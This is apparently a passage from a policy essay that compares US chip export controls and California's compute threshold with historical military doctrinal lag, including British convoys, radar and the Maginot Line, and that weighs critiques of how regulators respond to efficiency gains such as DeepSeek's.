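Kier would look for assumptions that people on opposite sides share. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over AI systems that build their own successors. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in compute before such systems arrive. Huang and his allies expect a more gradual change and want to keep China dependent on American chips. Both camps treat hardware as a source of power over China, though they disagree about who should get the chips.

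China's government has its own version of this belief. American critics of H200 sales thought the chip was too valuable to let China have. Beijing thought that depending on it was too dangerous. In Kier's account, France and Britain disagreed in much the same way about which kind of army would keep Germany weak.

According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of top AI companies also expect more compute to keep producing better models, and if they are right, AI could surpass people in every field within three to five years. The belief has spread to soldiers. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, Ma (2026) reports a retired general's warning that a shortage of compute would be "catastrophic".

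Large commercial interests depend on the same belief. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of the country's economic output. A company spending that much will be reluctant to tell legislators that compute matters less than it used to. But commercial interests don't all support the same policy. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group critical of the controls, says the memory-chip maker Micron has been a driving force behind a bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, while Nvidia has lobbied to sell China more chips.

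A belief can serve somebody's interests and still be true, and the evidence that compute helps the leading developers is good. Officials' behaviour would support Kier's explanation only if they were ignoring facts that contradict the belief. Howard Lutnick came close to doing so when he responded to DeepSeek by blaming weak enforcement, even though Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023. Officials do seem to have faced another objection, that the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, says American policymakers had come to accept this drawback.

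### Cheaper models and the ability to use them

Horowitz has applied his own approach to AI. His article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many uses, rather than to a specific weapon. His *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* adds that this generality will limit the advantage of being first in most applications, and that military uses could require a lot of organisational change.

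On this theory, an efficiency shock affects training and use differently. Training a leading model is still too expensive for all but a few organisations, but using a good one has become cheap, especially if its weights are open, so adoption depends mainly on an organisation's ability to change. The Diplomat (2025) reports that Chinese internet services, electric vehicles, schools and government offices were using DeepSeek's models within two months of its breakthrough, and suggests that China may have an advantage in competition over adoption. Fast installation is only weak evidence for that, because an office can add a chatbot without changing how it works.

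Ruzic's best example is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target. It costs about $30,000 to $35,000, and open-source trackers counted roughly 2,800 strikes by mid-2024. Its makers respond to problems in the field within weeks, while Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Ruzic concludes that constraints make armed forces adapt faster. But the 77.7% hit rate he gives is Russia's own claim, and the Lancet is a single weapon developed during a war.

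Ruzic distinguishes pressure to field weapons quickly and cheaply from a lack of resources, which can weaken an armed force. A chip shortage is mostly a lack of resources, so the Lancet offers little support for the claim that export controls make Chinese AI companies stronger. It does show that a force can gain a lot from AI that runs on small, cheap hardware. Horowitz's theory therefore works best for tasks that many models can do well enough, and less well for tasks such as finding software flaws, where the owner of the best model may be able to do things nobody else can.

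### Whether dropping compute policy would be premature

After DeepSeek released R1, some commentators wanted the United States to lift its chip controls. In testimony to Congress, Allen saw some merit in the claim that the controls had failed to hold back Chinese AI, but rejected the claim that developers no longer needed huge numbers of advanced chips. Lifting the controls then would have shown several of Kuo's signs of premature change, since the government would have hurriedly given up a tool in response to one company's success, with nothing to replace it.

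The same goes for compute thresholds. If California repealed its threshold before it had another way to identify frontier models, its other rules would have nothing to apply to. Kuo concludes in his dissertation, *Military Magic*, that the capabilities an armed force loses through innovation may matter as much as those it gains. That favours keeping the threshold while adding capability tests and better incident reports. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) similarly recommends combining targeted chip restrictions with steady investment in American research.

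But compute policy is much younger than the doctrines Kuo studied. The British army neglected methods that had helped win the First World War. The chip controls date from 2022 and the first American compute threshold from 2023, and a government that dropped either would be giving up a policy without a comparable record of success.

Kuo's explanation also applies only to organisations whose commitments are growing while their resources shrink. American AI companies don't fit because they are spending more every year, but a regulator might. The November rule requires the Bureau of Industry and Security to license advanced chips for five more countries. If the bureau's staff and budget shrink while that work grows, a quick technical fix could look very attractive. Kuo says of military planning that "we cannot outsource those answers to the military", and wants civilians and officers to work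 them out together (quoted in Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025)). Regulators similarly need AI companies' expertise but have different interests from them.

### Response times in four cases

The table compares two military changes with two changes in AI policy. Each total is the time from the first clear evidence to the new rule or practice.

| Case | First clear evidence | Official recognition | Changed rule or practice | Total |
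|---|---|---|---|---|
| British convoys | February 1917: escorted coal ships suffer few losses | April 1917: Admiralty approves a trial | September 1917: regular Atlantic convoys | 7 months |
| British radar | February 1935: test near Daventry | 1936: air force practises guiding fighters | September 1939: about 20 stations working | 55 months |
| Chip controls (A800 and H800) | November 2022: Nvidia offers the A800 | November 2022: officials notice the loophole | October 2023: licences required | 11 months |
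| California's compute threshold | March 2024: researchers estimate that efficiency nearly triples each year | September 2025: SB 53 orders yearly advice on updating the law | None by December 2026 | 33 months so far |

The Admiralty's seven-month delay over convoys is a famous failure, even though radar took the longest and was a success. The air force had to build its radar stations first, while the Admiralty already had the ships for a convoy trial. A delay should therefore be judged against the time the change requires and the harm done in the meantime.

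By that standard, California's delay looks bad. A legislature can change a number without building anything, and if efficiency triples each year, a threshold becomes about 20 times too high in 33 months. California also chose 10^26 FLOP 18 months after the evidence appeared. The delay over the A800 and H800 had a different cause. Officials saw the problem almost at once, so better monitoring would not have helped much.

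All these totals depend on where the count begins. The Admiralty's delay exceeds two years if counted from Germany's first submarine campaign in 1915, and California's is only 15 months if counted from when Newsom signed SB 53. The cases also differ in kind, because Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the rules, while the threshold went out of date through general progress. The H20 would match an efficiency shock more closely, but the government gave a different reason for restricting it and soon reversed the decision. Four cases chosen because their dates are fairly clear cannot show whether regulators are usually faster than armies.

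### Differences between regulators and armies

Kuo notes that combat gives armies feedback they cannot get in peacetime. AI regulators get new evidence every few weeks, whenever a company releases a model. R1 came out four months after o1 and a week after the US government published the Diffusion Rule. Regulators therefore have less excuse than a peacetime army for keeping an outdated belief.

But a new model is an ambiguous test of policy. R1 showed what DeepSeek could do with the chips it had, but not what it would have done with more. Both sides of the export control debate claimed it as evidence, much as British officers had argued over the armour trials. According to Rhodium Group, American policy went from "extreme confidence to creeping self-doubt" in just a week. Frequent evidence helps officials avoid lag but also gives them more chances to overreact.

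An army also owns the results of its exercises. A regulator depends on private companies for figures on training compute, pretraining loss and the internal use of models, and those companies may lobby against the rule the figures would support. Another ministry held the shipping figures that the Admiralty needed in 1917, whereas outsiders had to wait until November 2026 for OpenAI to publish its losses.

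Laws are usually harder to change than military manuals, which helps to explain California's delay. Export controls are more flexible, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can issue a new rule without a vote and, as in November, without first inviting comment. Congress may reduce that flexibility. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export control bills in April. The SAFE Chips Act, one of the bills the Internet Governance Project lists, would write into law a requirement to deny advanced chips to adversaries. That would make the controls harder for a president to trade away, but also harder for officials to revise when the technology changes.

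The comparison with doctrinal lag is weakest if chip controls are meant only to buy time. Wessner argues that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and the Internet Governance Project observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. Controls meant to delay China will eventually lose their effect, so they have not failed just because they weaken. They fail if the delay is too short to justify them, or if the government wastes the time gained.

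Slow rule-making can also use up the time a control is supposed to gain. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Rhodium Group points out that the press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile. To judge whether such a control is worthwhile, officials would need to state how much time they want and what they will do with it. Otherwise any delay, however short, can count as success. Compute thresholds can't be defended on the grounds that they cause delay, because their purpose is to identify models.

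### The Maginot Line and other comparisons

The most popular historical comparison in this debate is with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. *Is Stargate a $500 Billion Digital Maginot Line?* (2025), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, applies it to Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build enormous data centres. It argues that fixed defences always fail against a mobile opponent, and that DeepSeek had just shown the same about expensive computing infrastructure. Fair Observer (2025) quotes a *New York Times* editorial that described the French army as "stuck behind its defensive Maginot Line", but the editorial criticised expensive American weapons, not chip policy.

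The historian Alan Allport answered the editorial in *U.S. Strategists Keep Getting France’s Defeat Wrong* (2025). An excerpt in the Maxwell School's *Allport Article on Persistent Myths about France’s Maginot Line* (2025) explains that the French never expected the Line to defeat Germany by itself. They meant it to keep the fighting away from French industry and steer a German attack towards Belgium, where the French army would meet it. The Germans never took the Line by frontal assault, and some of its garrisons held out into July 1940, after the armistice. The Line also cost much less than modernising the French battle fleet.

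The popular version also has a political history. According to a *Book Review* of Passmore's history of the Line, de Gaulle's supporters blamed the fortifications because doing so made his enthusiasm for mobile warfare look better. The leaders of the Vichy government, which took power after the defeat, did not blame the fortifications.

The flyingpenguin post also counts Korea's demilitarised zone among fixed defences that "failed spectacularly", although no army has invaded across it since the armistice of 1953. It calls Stargate's budget taxpayer money, but the companies planned to raise it privately. The comparison would be doubtful even without these mistakes, because a data centre, unlike a fort, can become more useful as algorithms improve. Stargate could still turn out to be a bad investment, but the reasons would have little to do with why France was defeated in 1940.

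The Internet Governance Project argues, in effect, that officials are preparing for the last war. It claims that the Biden administration treated AI as another race for the atomic bomb, in which the first to finish would gain supreme power. This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who expects a single decisive finish, but it does not refute a policy of delay. The group also cites the recent war in Iran, where better chips and aircraft did not enable the United States to remove the regime or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. This example shows that technology does not guarantee victory, but few supporters of chip controls would deny that.

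Supporters of the controls also use a military comparison. The Asia Society calls the controls a technology siege and argues that it is working. It rejects the claim that they pushed China into making its own chips, because Beijing has pursued self-sufficiency since 2014. A siege is a better comparison than a wall because the controls work slowly and depend on stopping supplies, which is why smuggling and rented chips matter. But unlike a besieged city, which usually can't keep reducing the food it needs, AI developers can learn to need less compute.

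The Strategy Bridge draws a more careful lesson from 1940, that people today might make the same choices as the French, and for very good reasons. Allport's account of the Maginot Line also suggests a better comparison with chip controls. The Line worked, but the Germans broke through beyond its western end, where the French had prepared badly. Chip controls could likewise keep most advanced chips out of China but push its companies towards efficient methods, rented computing power and distillation. The United States could then lose its lead if it had prepared badly for competition in those areas.
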